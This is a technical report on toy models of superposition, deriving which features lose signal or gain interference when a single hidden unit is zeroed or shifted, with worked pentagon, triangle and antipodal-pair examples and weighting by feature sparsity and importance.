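# Predicting which features are damaged when one hidden unit is zeroed or shifted: toy models of superposition and transformer MLPs

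## Features, hidden units and interference in toy models

Toy models of superposition are small neural networks trained to store more properties of an input than they have hidden units. The properties have to share the units, so one unit usually carries part of several properties. If we set a single unit to zero on every input, which properties does the network get wrong, and can we predict them from the weights?

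It is hard even to ask which features are damaged when a hidden unit in a large language model is changed, because nobody has a complete list of what the model represents. Toy models avoid this problem because the experimenter chooses the features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) introduced the toy model that much later work has reused.

### The data and the network

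A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a floppy ear in a vision model or a reference to a famous person in a language model. In the toy model, the input is a list x of n numbers, and each number x_i is a feature.

Elhage and colleagues generate these numbers to imitate features in real data, which are mostly absent and differ in how much they matter. Each x_i is zero with probability S_i, the feature's sparsity, and is otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The activation probability is p_i = 1 − S_i, so a feature with sparsity 0.95 is active in one input out of twenty, with an average value of 0.5 when active. In the basic experiments, the features are independent and all have the same sparsity. Each feature also has an importance I_i, the weight on its errors in the training loss. In one of their small experiments, with 20 features and 5 hidden units,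 importance falls off as 0.7^i, so the tenth feature counts for about 4% as much as the first.

The network has two steps:

h = Wx

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The matrix W has m rows and n columns, with m smaller than n. The first step compresses n features into m hidden units. The second step estimates all n features from those hidden units, using the transpose of W and one bias b_i per feature, and then applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This is called the ReLU-output model because the ReLU is applied at the output. The hidden units are weighted sums with no activation function. In this report, "neuron" refers only to units that have an activation function, so these are called "hidden units".

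Training minimises the squared error, weighted by importance and summed over inputs:

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x'_i)²

Column i of W, written W_i, is the embedding of feature i, the direction that represents the feature in the hidden layer. If only features 3 and 8 are active, with values 0.6 and 0.2, the hidden layer contains 0.6 W_3 + 0.2 W_8. Row k of W lists how strongly each of the n features feeds into hidden unit k.

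### How one feature disturbs the reading of another

Substituting the first step into the second gives x' = ReLU(WᵀWx + b). The network's output for a given x therefore depends only on b and the n-by-n matrix G = WᵀW, called the overlap matrix. Its entry G_ij is the inner product of embeddings i and j, which equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), calls G the Gram matrix, and *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) calls it the interference matrix.

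Written out for a single feature, the output is

x'_i = ReLU( G_ii x_i + Σ_{j≠i} G_ij x_j + b_i )

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, split the reading in the same way. The first term is the feature's own signal. Its coefficient G_ii is the squared length of the feature's embedding W_i, which is close to 1 for a feature the network stores well. The sum is the interference from every other active feature whose embedding is not at right angles to W_i. The last term is the bias.

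Suppose feature 1 is absent and feature 2 is active at 0.8. With G_12 = −0.5 and no bias, the interference on feature 1 is −0.4, which the ReLU correctly sets to 0. If G_12 is 0.3 instead, the interference is 0.24 and the ReLU leaves it unchanged, so the model outputs 0.24 for an absent feature. A bias b_1 of −0.24 or lower would remove this error.

This asymmetry is what makes superposition worth its cost. Elhage and colleagues sort the loss by how many features are active at once. When features are very sparse, nearly all inputs contain none or one. Inputs with none only penalise positive biases. For inputs with one active feature, at its full value of 1, the loss is

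Σ_i I_i (1 − ReLU(G_ii + b_i))² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j ReLU(G_ij + b_j)²

The first sum is the error on the feature that is present, and the second is the error from false readings of absent features. Pairs with negative G_ij + b_j add nothing to the second sum. In a linear network the corresponding term is I_j G_ij², so a negative overlap adds as much to the loss as a positive one of the same size, and storing more features than dimensions never lowers the loss.

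The bias also lowers the readings of features that are present, as Shi and colleagues note. Suppose five features are arranged at equal angles in a hidden layer of two units, forming a regular pentagon. Neighbouring embeddings of length 1 are 72 degrees apart and overlap by about 0.31. A bias of −0.31 removes the false readings of the neighbours, but a feature with value 1 then reads as 0.69. Longer embeddings raise this reading but also increase the overlap. Eliminating all false readings while keeping the reading correct at 1 requires a bias of about −0.45 and a squared length of about 1.45, and a feature with value 0.5 then reads as only 0.28. The trained pentagons of Elhage and colleagues are a compromise, with a slight negative bias and somewhat longer embeddings to compensate.

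Negative interference causes error only when two features are active together. The simplest case is an antipodal pair, in which two features share one hidden unit with weights 1 and −1. If their values are 0.9 and 0.4, the unit holds 0.5, and the network outputs 0.5 for the first feature and 0 for the second. Shi and colleagues analyze a version where each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Both outputs are correct unless both features are 1, which happens with probability p², so the total expected squared error is 2p². Storing one feature perfectly and always outputting 0 for the other gives an expected squared error of p. Sharing the unit therefore gives a lower error whenever p is below one half, and at p = 0.05 the error is ten times smaller. This advantage depends on the ReLU. A linear readout of the same unit recovers at most half of each feature's variance, however rare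 the features are.

The work above treats interference as noise, which is reasonable for independent features. Prieto and colleagues trained the same kind of network on word occurrences in real text and found that interference can also help. For example, "December" and "Christmas" tend to appear together, so the overlap between their embeddings helps the network read out one when the other is present.

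### Feature dimensionality

The overlap matrix has n² entries, and a single number per feature is often handier. Elhage and colleagues define the dimensionality of feature i as

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

where Ŵ_i is W_i rescaled to length 1. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents the feature. The denominator projects every embedding, including W_i itself, onto the direction of W_i, and so measures how crowded that direction is. The result is the fraction of a hidden dimension that the feature has to itself, from 0 to 1. In an antipodal pair each feature finds itself and one exact opposite along its direction, which gives 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. For a triangle the sum is 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3.

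| Arrangement (embeddings of length 1) | Features | Dimensions | Overlaps with the other features | D_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −1/2, −1/2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −1/3, −1/3, −1/3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.31 (twice), −0.81 (twice) | 2/5 |

In each row the number of features times D_i equals the number of dimensions. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) calls D_i capacity and proves that its total across features cannot exceed the number of dimensions. Trained models come close to this limit. In a replication in *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), 16 or 17 features shared five dimensions, and their D_i added up to roughly the number of dimensions. The tidy shapes also appear in practice, at least in small models. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026)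 reports antipodal pairs with cosines of −0.9998 and −0.9999 in a trained toy model.

D_i squares the overlaps between embeddings, so it ignores their sign, which matters for predicting damage. Two features with opposite embeddings have D_i = 1/2, and so do two features with identical embeddings, though the network can separate only the opposite pair. Shi and colleagues warn more generally that D_i describes the geometry of the embeddings and doesn't determine how accurately a feature is read or how a network uses it.

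### What training does with a feature

Training has three possible outcomes for a feature. The feature may get its own dimension, with D_i = 1 and no interference. It may share dimensions with other features, with D_i between 0 and 1. Or the network may not store it, in which case its embedding shrinks to nearly zero. Scherlis and colleagues derive the same three outcomes for a related network with quadratic activations, where the most important features each get a full dimension, those in the middle share, and the network does not store the rest. Sparsity and importance therefore help determine the geometry, and they also enter the calculation of total damage.

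If the network does not store a feature, every overlap in that feature's row of G is close to zero and its output is just the bias. The best constant guess is the feature's average value, which is p_i/2 for this data. Switching off a hidden unit does not change this output, because the hidden layer does not represent the feature.

A feature's importance and frequency are not always enough to predict whether a model will store it. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained models on 10,000 equally important and equally frequent features, with 50 active on average. In narrow models, the features still split into two groups, one with embedding lengths around 1 and the other with lengths near zero. The models stored every feature only above a certain width. Predictions about a particular model therefore have to start from its measured embedding lengths, ‖W_i‖.

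The three outcomes are not quite exhaustive either. Shi and colleagues cite an exact calculation by Tom McGrath for two features and one hidden unit without biases. When both features are important and frequent, the best solution can give them the same weight, about 0.71 each, so the unit represents their sum and doesn't distinguish between them.

### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) observes that if a layer stores more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one of them. But neurons can be just as polysemantic in a layer with enough neurons to give each feature its own. Polysemantic neurons therefore don't prove that a layer uses superposition, though people often treat them as a sign of it.

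If two features have embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1) in a layer of two hidden units, each unit responds to one feature. Rotating both embeddings by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), makes each unit respond to both features. The embeddings are still at right angles, so their overlap is zero and the network still reads both features back without interference. The units mix features only because of the choice of axes. This is polysemanticity without superposition, since superposition depends on the angles between embeddings and no rotation changes those angles.

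Such rotations do not change the ReLU-output model's outputs, its loss or any D_i. Elhage and colleagues point out that multiplying W by any rotation matrix O gives an identical network, because (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW. Training therefore does not favor embeddings that line up with hidden units, unless the units have an activation function that singles out their axes.

The effect of zeroing a unit depends on the axes. In the first version of the two-feature network, zeroing the first unit removes feature 1 and leaves feature 2 intact. In the rotated version, zeroing it damages both features. The two networks have the same overlap matrix and the same dimensionalities, so neither quantity can identify which features a given unit carries. Identifying them requires the unit's row of W.

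## Calculating the damage from the weights and angles

A hidden unit in the ReLU-output model affects the outputs only through its row of W, which lists the unit's weight for every feature. That row, the overlap matrix G and the biases are therefore enough to calculate the effect of changing the unit, without retraining the network. The formulas follow algebraically from the model that Elhage and colleagues published, but their paper does not report them. The worked numbers are also derived rather than reported, even where the weights come from other papers.

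### Shifting a unit

Write z_i for the sum that enters the ReLU at output i:

z_i = Σ_k W_ki h_k + b_i

W_ki is the weight that connects unit k and feature i. Adding δ to unit k, without changing the other units, changes each of the n outputs z_i by δW_ki. The change is largest for features with large weights on the unit and zero for features with zero weight.

The sign of z_i determines whether the change shows in the output. On an input with no active features, every hidden unit is 0 and z_i equals the bias. If the bias is negative, the output stays at 0 until δW_ki exceeds |b_i|. Beyond that point the false reading is δW_ki − |b_i|. With a weight of 0.8 and a bias of −0.1, the threshold is δ = 0.1/0.8 = 0.125.

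An active feature normally has a positive z_i, so there is no threshold to cross and its output changes by δW_ki, up or down, though it cannot fall below 0. The table shows the same feature under several shifts, assuming an embedding of length 1 and no other active features.

| Shift δ | Output when the feature is absent | Output when the feature has value 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.2 | 0 | 0.24 |
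| 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.125 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

A small upward shift makes this network slightly more accurate because it offsets the bias, which had lowered the active feature's reading from 0.5 to 0.4. A shift of 0.125 cancels the bias exactly, and any larger shift makes both outputs too high. A downward shift can at most erase the reading, while an upward shift can raise an output without limit. For a feature with a weight of −0.8, the directions are reversed, and it gives a false reading only when δ is below −0.125.

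When other features are active, their interference means z_i no longer equals the bias, and the threshold becomes −z_i/W_ki, provided the weight is positive and z_i is negative. If our absent feature receives interference of −0.3 from another feature, its z_i is −0.4, and the unit has to rise by 0.5 before a false reading appears. With interference of +0.06, z_i is −0.04 and a shift of 0.05 is enough. If the interference exceeds 0.1, the feature has a false reading even without a shift, and any shift moves that reading in proportion.

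### Zeroing a unit

Zeroing is a shift whose size depends on the input. If the unit holds h_k, setting it to zero shifts it by δ = −h_k, and z_i changes by −W_ki h_k. Nothing changes when the unit is already at 0, as it is on the empty input and on inputs where the contributions to the unit cancel, such as an antipodal pair with both features equally active.

The value of the unit is h_k = Σ_j W_kj x_j, so each active feature j changes z_i by −W_ki W_kj x_j. This has the same effect as replacing the overlap matrix G with

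G − r_k r_kᵀ

where r_k is the row of W for unit k, written as a column of n numbers, and r_k r_kᵀ is the n-by-n table of the products W_ki W_kj. Entry by entry:

G_ii becomes G_ii − W_ki²

G_ij becomes G_ij − W_ki W_kj

This also follows from the definition of G. Each overlap is a sum with one term per hidden unit, G_ij = Σ_k W_ki W_kj, and zeroing unit k deletes that unit's term. Geometrically, this removes the k-th coordinate of every embedding, which projects it onto the other m − 1 axes. Zeroing two units deletes two terms, so the combined change to G is the sum of the separate changes, but this generally isn't true of the outputs because the ReLU is nonlinear. The biases stay the same, although training had fitted them to the old overlaps.

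The diagonal entry gives the lost signal, the part of a feature's own reading that disappears. Zeroing hidden unit k lowers feature i's reading by W_ki² times the feature's value. Because the weight is squared, small weights matter very little. A feature of unit length loses 1% of its signal if its weight at the zeroed unit is 0.1, and 81% if its weight is 0.9. The effect of a shift grows with the weight itself rather than its square.

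Off the diagonal, zeroing the unit reduces the overlap between two features whose weights on it have the same sign. It increases the overlap between two features whose weights have opposite signs, because the unit was helping the network tell them apart. The direction of the change matters because the ReLU removes negative interference. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) likewise identifies positive inner products as the harmful ones, because they are likely to corrupt the reconstruction.

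The two features at right angles in the earlier example have embeddings (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). They have opposite signs on the first unit, so zeroing it raises their overlap from 0 to 0.5. Each feature also keeps only 0.5 of its own signal. With no bias, if feature 1 alone is active at 1, the network outputs 0.5 for both features, so the output doesn't show which one was active. The features have the same sign on the second unit, so zeroing that unit instead lowers their overlap to −0.5. The network still outputs 0.5 for feature 1, but it correctly outputs 0 for feature 2.

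Zeroing a unit removes a row of W, which has a different effect from removing a column. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) breaks the weights of the same toy model into parts and treats each column as a separate mechanism. The network uses a column only when the corresponding feature is active, so ablating the columns of inactive features has little effect on the output. Zeroing a row affects every feature with a nonzero weight on that unit, and the damage can occur when any of those features is active.

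The formula extends to networks that use different weights to write features in and read them out. Shi and colleagues call the readout directions V_i, and VᵀW replaces G. Zeroing unit k subtracts V_ki W_kj from entry ij, so feature i's own signal falls by V_ki W_ki. If the two weights have opposite signs, this product is negative and zeroing the unit strengthens the signal. That can't happen in the ReLU-output model, where the signal falls by W_ki², which is never negative.

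### How the losses add up

If we zero each hidden unit in turn, restoring it before moving to the next, the losses of a single feature add up to a fixed amount:

Σ_k W_ki² = ‖W_i‖²

For example, a feature with embedding (0.6, 0.8) loses 0.36 of its signal when one unit is zeroed and 0.64 when the other is. A feature of unit length can lose everything at one unit or 1/m at each of the m units, but its losses always add up to 1. The terms W_ki W_kj likewise add up, over all units, to the overlap G_ij. G_ij is 0 for two features at right angles, so the changes in their overlap cancel, as in the example above, with +0.5 at one unit and −0.5 at the other.

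Adding up the losses of all features at a single unit gives the squared length of that unit's row:

Σ_i W_ki² = ‖r_k‖²

This total is also the k-th diagonal entry of the m-by-m matrix F = WWᵀ. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls F the frame operator and uses it to study how all the features in a layer share its dimensions. F also gives the total for directions that are not hidden units, because the squared projections of the embeddings onto any direction u of length 1 add up to uᵀFu.

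When that total is the same for every direction, the embeddings form a tight frame. The squared lengths of n unit-length embeddings add up to n, and a tight frame divides this equally among m units, so each unit's total is n/m. With five features in two dimensions, zeroing either unit of a tight frame therefore removes a total of 2.5. Tight frames are a natural arrangement to expect because, as Shi and colleagues explain, they minimize the sum of squared overlaps among unit-length embeddings.

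Trained models come close to forming a tight frame, but often in separate groups of features. Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 toy models with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 hidden units, and found that the feature dimensionalities D_i added up to roughly the number of units. They prove that when the sum exactly equals the number of units, the features split into groups at right angles to each other, and each group forms a tight frame within its own dimensions. In the sparsest models, the sum fell slightly short, and a few features were spread over several groups.

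Different groups can be crowded to different degrees, so the units need not all carry the same total. Ivanov and colleagues illustrate their theory with five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle on the first two units, while "heads" and "tails" form an antipodal pair on the third. Squaring the weights they give yields the signal that each feature loses:

| Zeroed unit | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Heads | Tails | Total |
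|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Unit 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Unit 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Each column adds up to 1, the squared length of the embedding, and the totals add up to 5, the number of features.

Even without a tight frame, the total damage from zeroing a hidden unit averages the sum of all squared embedding lengths divided by m. Elhage and colleagues plotted the inverse of this average, which they called "dimensions per feature", for models with 400 features and 30 hidden units. As they varied sparsity, the curve tended to stay at 1 and at 1/2, the value at which features form antipodal pairs. The average total damage is 1 at the first plateau and 2 at the second.

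Correlated features can make the total much smaller. Prieto and colleagues compare two ways of storing n features in m units. If the network uses the ReLU to filter out interference, embeddings need a length of about 1, and the average total per unit is about n/m. If a few patterns of co-occurrence explain most of the data, the network can instead project its input onto m such patterns. The squared lengths then add up to m, so the average is 1 per unit. With 10,000 words and 1,000 hidden units, one of the sizes they trained, the average is about 10 for the first method and 1 for the second. The trained networks can combine both methods.

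A smaller total doesn't mean that zeroing does less harm in such a network. With a pure projection of that size, a word's own signal supplies on average only a tenth of its coefficient, and much of the coefficient comes from words that tend to appear with it. Zeroing a unit also removes part of those words' contribution, which W_ki² leaves out. The complete change in z_i is always −W_ki h_k.

### A pentagon with one unit at zero

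In the pentagon, the damage can differ widely between features that are otherwise alike. The five embeddings have length 1 and lie at angles of 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees, and there are no biases. A feature's weight on the horizontal unit is the cosine of its angle, and its weight on the vertical unit is the sine.

| Feature | Angle | Weight on horizontal unit | Signal lost when zeroing it | Weight on vertical unit | Signal lost when zeroing it |
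|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.309 | 0.095 | 0.951 | 0.905 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.809 | 0.655 | 0.588 | 0.345 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.809 | 0.655 | −0.588 | 0.345 |
| 5 | 288° | 0.309 | 0.095 | −0.951 | 0.905 |
| Total | | | 2.5 | | 2.5 |

Zeroing the horizontal unit erases feature 1. Features 2 and 5 keep about 90% of their own signal, and features 3 and 4 keep about a third.

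Zeroing a unit can increase interference between features as well as weaken their signals. Features 2 and 3 are neighbours in the pentagon, with an overlap of 0.309. Their weights on the horizontal unit have opposite signs, so zeroing it raises the overlap by 0.309 × 0.809 = 0.25, to 0.559. When only feature 3 is active, at its full value of 1, the intact network outputs 1 for feature 3 and 0.309 for each of its neighbours, features 2 and 4. After zeroing, it outputs 0.345 for feature 3 and 0.559 for feature 2, so its largest output is for a feature that is absent.

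Feature 2 shows the opposite combination. When it alone is active, its own reading falls only from 1 to 0.905, but the false reading of feature 3 rises from 0.309 to 0.559. Ranking features by lost signal would put feature 2 among the least damaged and miss this large error. Zeroing the horizontal unit also removes some errors. Features 3 and 4 have the same sign on that unit, so zeroing it lowers their overlap from 0.309 to −0.345, and they no longer cause false readings of each other.

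Zeroing the vertical unit instead doesn't change feature 1's own signal or any of its overlaps, because its weight on that unit is 0. Features 2 and 5 now lose the most signal, 0.905 each. They have the same weight on the remaining horizontal unit, as do features 3 and 4, so the network can no longer distinguish the members of either pair. If feature 3 alone is active, the network outputs 0.655 for both feature 3 and feature 4.

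Zeroing either unit does nearly the same total damage, so the choice of unit mostly affects which features are damaged. The summed squared error over five inputs, each with a single feature at value 1, is 0.95 for the intact network and about 3.13 with either unit at zero.

Trained pentagons have negative biases and longer embeddings, which change these numbers. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) calculates the bias and embedding length for data in which every input has exactly one active feature. For a regular pentagon, the loss is stationary at an embedding length of 1.170 and a bias of −0.282, so no small change to the weights lowers it to first order. The squared length is then 1.37, and the squared weights of each hidden unit sum to 3.42 instead of 2.5.

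The biases make the confusion between features 2 and 3 worse. With feature 3 alone at value 1 and the horizontal unit at zero, the outputs are 0.19 for feature 3 and 0.48 for feature 2, compared with 1.09 and 0.14 in the intact network. The remaining signal for feature 3 is 0.473 times its value, which exceeds the bias only for values above 0.60. Below that, the output for feature 3 is zero. The false output for feature 2 starts at 0.37, so when feature 3 alone is present at a value between 0.37 and 0.60, the damaged network outputs only feature 2.

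The same weights also determine how far a unit must shift before features give false readings on an empty input. Raising the horizontal unit produces false readings for feature 1 starting at δ = 0.24 and for features 2 and 5 starting at δ = 0.78. Lowering it produces them for features 3 and 4 starting at δ = −0.30. All five features have the same bias, so these thresholds differ only because the features' weights on the unit differ.

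Zeroing a unit can also remove part of a feature's embedding without affecting the output. Chen and colleagues describe pentagons in a network with six features, where the sixth can keep a short embedding without changing the loss. Its bias is negative enough to cancel its own signal at every value, so that signal produces no output even before a unit is zeroed. One should therefore check that a feature's own signal produces an output in the intact network before counting W_ki² as damage.

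### The same angles with different damage

To predict which features are damaged, we need each embedding's angle to the axis of the zeroed unit. The angles between embeddings aren't enough. In the pentagon, they are the same whichever unit we zero, yet feature 1 loses all its signal in one case and none in the other. If an embedding is at angle φ to the unit's axis, the feature's weight on that unit is the embedding's length times cos φ, and the signal it loses is the squared length times cos²φ.

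Training does not determine this orientation, because rotating the hidden layer leaves the outputs and the loss unchanged. Chen and colleagues point out that every solution in two dimensions therefore belongs to a continuous family. For the pentagon, this family includes an equally good network for every angle of rotation. Two training runs could produce pentagons with the same angles between features, the same biases and the same loss, yet respond differently when we zero the first unit.

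This also limits what we can learn from plots of trained models. Elhage and colleagues rotated their two-dimensional solutions into a common orientation before plotting them, which makes the shapes easier to compare. But the plots don't show how the embeddings lay relative to the original hidden units, so readers can't tell from them which features each unit carried.

A square is an even simpler case, with four embeddings that form two antipodal pairs at right angles. If the pairs lie along the two hidden units, zeroing one unit erases two features and leaves the other two intact. If the square is rotated by 45 degrees, zeroing one unit removes half of each feature's signal. The fractions lost across the four features add up to 2 in both cases.

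Rotation can also spread the damage across features that don't interfere with each other. Scherlis and colleagues show that when embeddings make full use of the available dimensions, they fall into blocks, and features in different blocks don't interfere. Zeroing a unit preserves this separation if each unit belongs to a single block, as in the games example, where the third unit carries only "heads" and "tails".

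Suppose we rotate that layer so that one unit points halfway between the first and third of the original axes. The weights on the new unit are 0.71 for "heads", −0.71 for "tails", −0.71 for "scissors", and 0.35 for both "rock" and "paper". Before we zero the unit, "heads" and "scissors" have an overlap of 0, so neither feature affects the reading of the other. Zeroing it raises their overlap to 0.5. With no biases, an input that contains only "heads" then reads as 0.5 "heads" and 0.5 "scissors".

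If we know only the overlap matrix, the best we can do is average over all possible rotations. A random rotation leaves the length of W_i unchanged and makes every direction equally likely. The squares of its m coordinates always add up to ‖W_i‖², and no coordinate differs from the others on average, so a feature loses on average

‖W_i‖²/m

when we zero a given unit. The overlaps shrink by the same proportion, from G_ij to (1 − 1/m)G_ij on average. An average network therefore shows an even weakening of all readings, although most individual networks don't behave that way.

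For any particular feature, this average is a poor prediction. The squared coordinate of a random unit-length embedding has a standard deviation of

√(2(m − 1) / (m²(m + 2)))

With two hidden units, the standard deviation is 0.35 and the mean is 0.5. With 20 units, they are 0.066 and 0.05. Widening the layer reduces both numbers but doesn't make the prediction more accurate relative to the mean, since the standard deviation is about 1.4 times the mean for large m. At 20 units, about two thirds of randomly oriented features lose less than the average, while a few lose several times the average.

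With the pentagon, rotating the layer changes which features have large losses, but the five losses always have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.35. With the square, rotation also changes how uneven the losses are. All the features lose the same amount at 45 degrees, and the losses are as uneven as possible when the features line up with the hidden units.

If G is available, we don't need to know the whole row of W. The embeddings of m independent features span the hidden layer, so the unit's weights on those m features and G determine its weights on all the others. In the pentagon, two weights are enough. If the weights for features 1 and 2 are 1 and 0.309, the pentagon's angles determine the other three.

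### When the unit lies along a feature

The angles between embeddings are enough when we know that the unit points in the same direction as one of the features. If unit k lies along feature i, then the angle between the unit and any other embedding W_j is θ_ij, the angle between the two features. Feature i loses all of its own signal. Feature j loses ‖W_j‖² cos²θ_ij, which for an embedding of length 1 is simply

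cos²θ_ij

A feature at right angles to feature i loses nothing, one at 60 degrees loses a quarter, and one pointing in the opposite direction loses everything.

The total signal lost by all features is the sum of the squared projections of their embeddings onto the direction of W_i. This sum is the denominator of D_i, the fraction of a hidden dimension that feature i has to itself, so the total is ‖W_i‖²/D_i, or 1/D_i when feature i has length 1. A feature with its own dimension has D_i = 1, and zeroing a unit that lies along it removes only that feature's signal. The more other features overlap with the direction, the more signal they lose.

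| Arrangement (embeddings of length 1) | D_i | Lost by feature i | Lost by each other feature | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Triangle | 2/3 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Tetrahedron | 3/4 | 1 | 0.111 | 1.333 |
| Pentagon | 2/5 | 1 | 0.095 (two features), 0.655 (two features) | 2.5 |

Ivanov and colleagues write D_i = ‖W_i‖²/κ_i, which gives the same connection for any weight matrix. Here κ_i = Ŵ_iᵀFŴ_i is the total squared projection onto the direction of W_i. In terms of damage, κ_i is the total signal the layer loses when a hidden unit aligned with feature i is zeroed.

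The overlaps after zeroing also follow from G alone. With the unit along feature i, its weight for feature j is G_ij/√G_ii, so the overlap of any two features j and l changes from G_jl to

G_jl − G_ij G_il / G_ii

This calculation works in any orientation if we remove the direction of W_i from the hidden layer instead of zeroing a hidden unit. To do this, we project h onto Ŵ_i and subtract the result from h. Rotating the layer doesn't change the removed direction relative to the features, so the damage is the same in networks with the same G and biases.

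D_i gives the total lost signal, but not whether the remaining features interfere. In a triangle, removing the direction of feature 1 leaves features 2 and 3 with squared lengths of 0.75 and an overlap of −0.75. They become an antipodal pair, slightly shorter than before, and with no biases neither produces a false reading of the other. In a tetrahedron, the three remaining features have squared lengths of 8/9 and overlaps of −4/9, so they form a triangle. The ReLU still removes the interference when only one feature is active.

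The pentagon's four remaining features have to share one dimension, so they don't form a smaller regular shape. Their coordinates are 0.951, 0.588, −0.588 and −0.951. Features on the same side of zero have a positive overlap, so the network confuses feature 2 with feature 3 and feature 4 with feature 5.

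## Weighting the damage by sparsity, importance and co-occurrence

When we zero hidden unit k, feature i loses W_ki² times its value. This formula doesn't include the feature's activation probability or importance, so a feature that appears in half of all inputs can lose the same signal as one that appears in one input out of a million. During training, however, both quantities help determine the weights, and therefore which features share a unit. After zeroing, they determine how heavily each error counts in the loss, which includes the error on every input where it occurs and multiplies it by the importance of the misread feature.

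### Average error and error when active

Suppose two features form an antipodal pair on one hidden unit, with weights 1 and −1 and no biases. For simplicity, each feature is 1 when active and 0 otherwise. The common feature is active with probability 0.1 and the rare one with probability 0.001, independently.

The intact network makes errors only when both features are active and cancel, which happens on one input in 10,000. Zeroing the hidden unit makes both outputs 0 on every input, so each active feature adds a squared error of 1.

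| | Common feature (0.1) | Rare feature (0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of own signal lost | 1 | 1 |
| Average error, intact | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Average error, unit at zero | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Rise in average error | 0.0999 | 0.0009 |
| Error when active, intact | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Error when active, unit at zero | 1 | 1 |

Zeroing destroys both readings, yet the average error rises 111 times as much for the common feature as for the rare one. The rare feature would need 111 times the importance to add as much to the loss. If feature values are instead uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, both increases shrink to about a third of their size and the ratio becomes 105.

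Average error shows how much a unit contributes to the network's performance on its usual data, since the loss is the sum of the features' average errors weighted by importance. Error when active shows whether the network still reads a feature when it is present. Someone who relies on a network to spot a rare disease needs the second measure, and would be badly misled by a rise of 0.0009 in average error. Shi and colleagues draw a similar distinction between a decoder's average error and its error on a particular combination of active features. The two measures already differ in the intact network, which misses the rare feature in a tenth of its appearances because the common feature is present that often, but this adds only 0.0001 to the average error.

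A third measure, R², divides the average error by the feature's variance and subtracts the result from 1. R² is 1 for a perfect reading and 0 for one no better than always guessing the feature's average. Before zeroing, it is 0.999 for the common feature and 0.90 for the rare one. Afterwards it is slightly below 0 for both, because always outputting 0 is a little worse than guessing the average. R² therefore puts rare and common features on a similar scale, but it doesn't show how much either contributes to the loss.

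### False readings depend on the other feature's frequency

A feature's own lost signal matters only when the feature is present. A false reading happens when it is absent and some other feature is active, so the frequency that matters is the other feature's. If on/off features are rare enough that we can ignore inputs with several active at once, zeroing raises the expected loss by approximately

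Σ_i I_i p_i [(1 − r'_ii)² − (1 − r_ii)²] + Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} I_i p_j [(r'_ij)² − (r_ij)²]

Here r_ij = ReLU(G_ij + b_i) is the reading of feature i when only feature j is active, and r'_ij is the same reading after the hidden unit is zeroed. Terms with I_i p_i measure errors on active features. The terms for false readings use the importance of the feature being read and the probability of the feature that is active.

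These two contributions can differ greatly in size. Consider the regular pentagon without biases, where feature 3 is active with probability 0.1 and feature 2 with probability 0.001. When feature 3 is active, zeroing the horizontal unit raises the false reading of feature 2 from 0.309 to 0.559. This increases the squared error by 0.217 on about a tenth of all inputs. Feature 2's reading when it is active itself falls from 1 to 0.905, which adds a squared error of 0.009 on one input in a thousand.

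| | Added by the feature's own lost signal | Added by false readings that the other feature causes |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 2 (probability 0.001) | 0.000009 | 0.0217 |
| Feature 3 (probability 0.1) | 0.0428 | 0.0002 |

For feature 2, false readings add about 2,400 times as much average error as the lost signal does. Error when active leaves out every input that lacks the feature, so it excludes these false readings and shows almost no damage to feature 2. But if we counted any reading above 0.5 as a detection, about 99% of the detections of feature 2 would now be wrong. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would fix this for on/off features, but not for features whose values vary.

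In the intact network, feature 1 also causes a false reading of feature 2. Zeroing the horizontal unit removes this false reading, which lowers feature 2's error by 0.095 each time feature 1 appears alone. If feature 1 were more than about 2.3 times as common as feature 3, zeroing the unit would lower feature 2's average error. With the same weights, zeroing a unit can therefore raise or lower a feature's average error, depending on how often other features appear.

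Training on such unequal frequencies would distort the regular pentagon. Even before zeroing, feature 3 alone adds 0.0095 to feature 2's average error, while always outputting 0 for feature 2 would give an average error of only 0.001. Dropping feature 2 or giving it a more negative bias would therefore reduce the error. Elhage and colleagues tested the effect of varying one feature's frequency, starting with five equally important features, each active on 5% of inputs, in two hidden units. The other embeddings moved away from the feature when it was made more frequent and closer when it was made rarer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution changed abruptly to two antipodal pairs, with the rare feature's embedding at zero.

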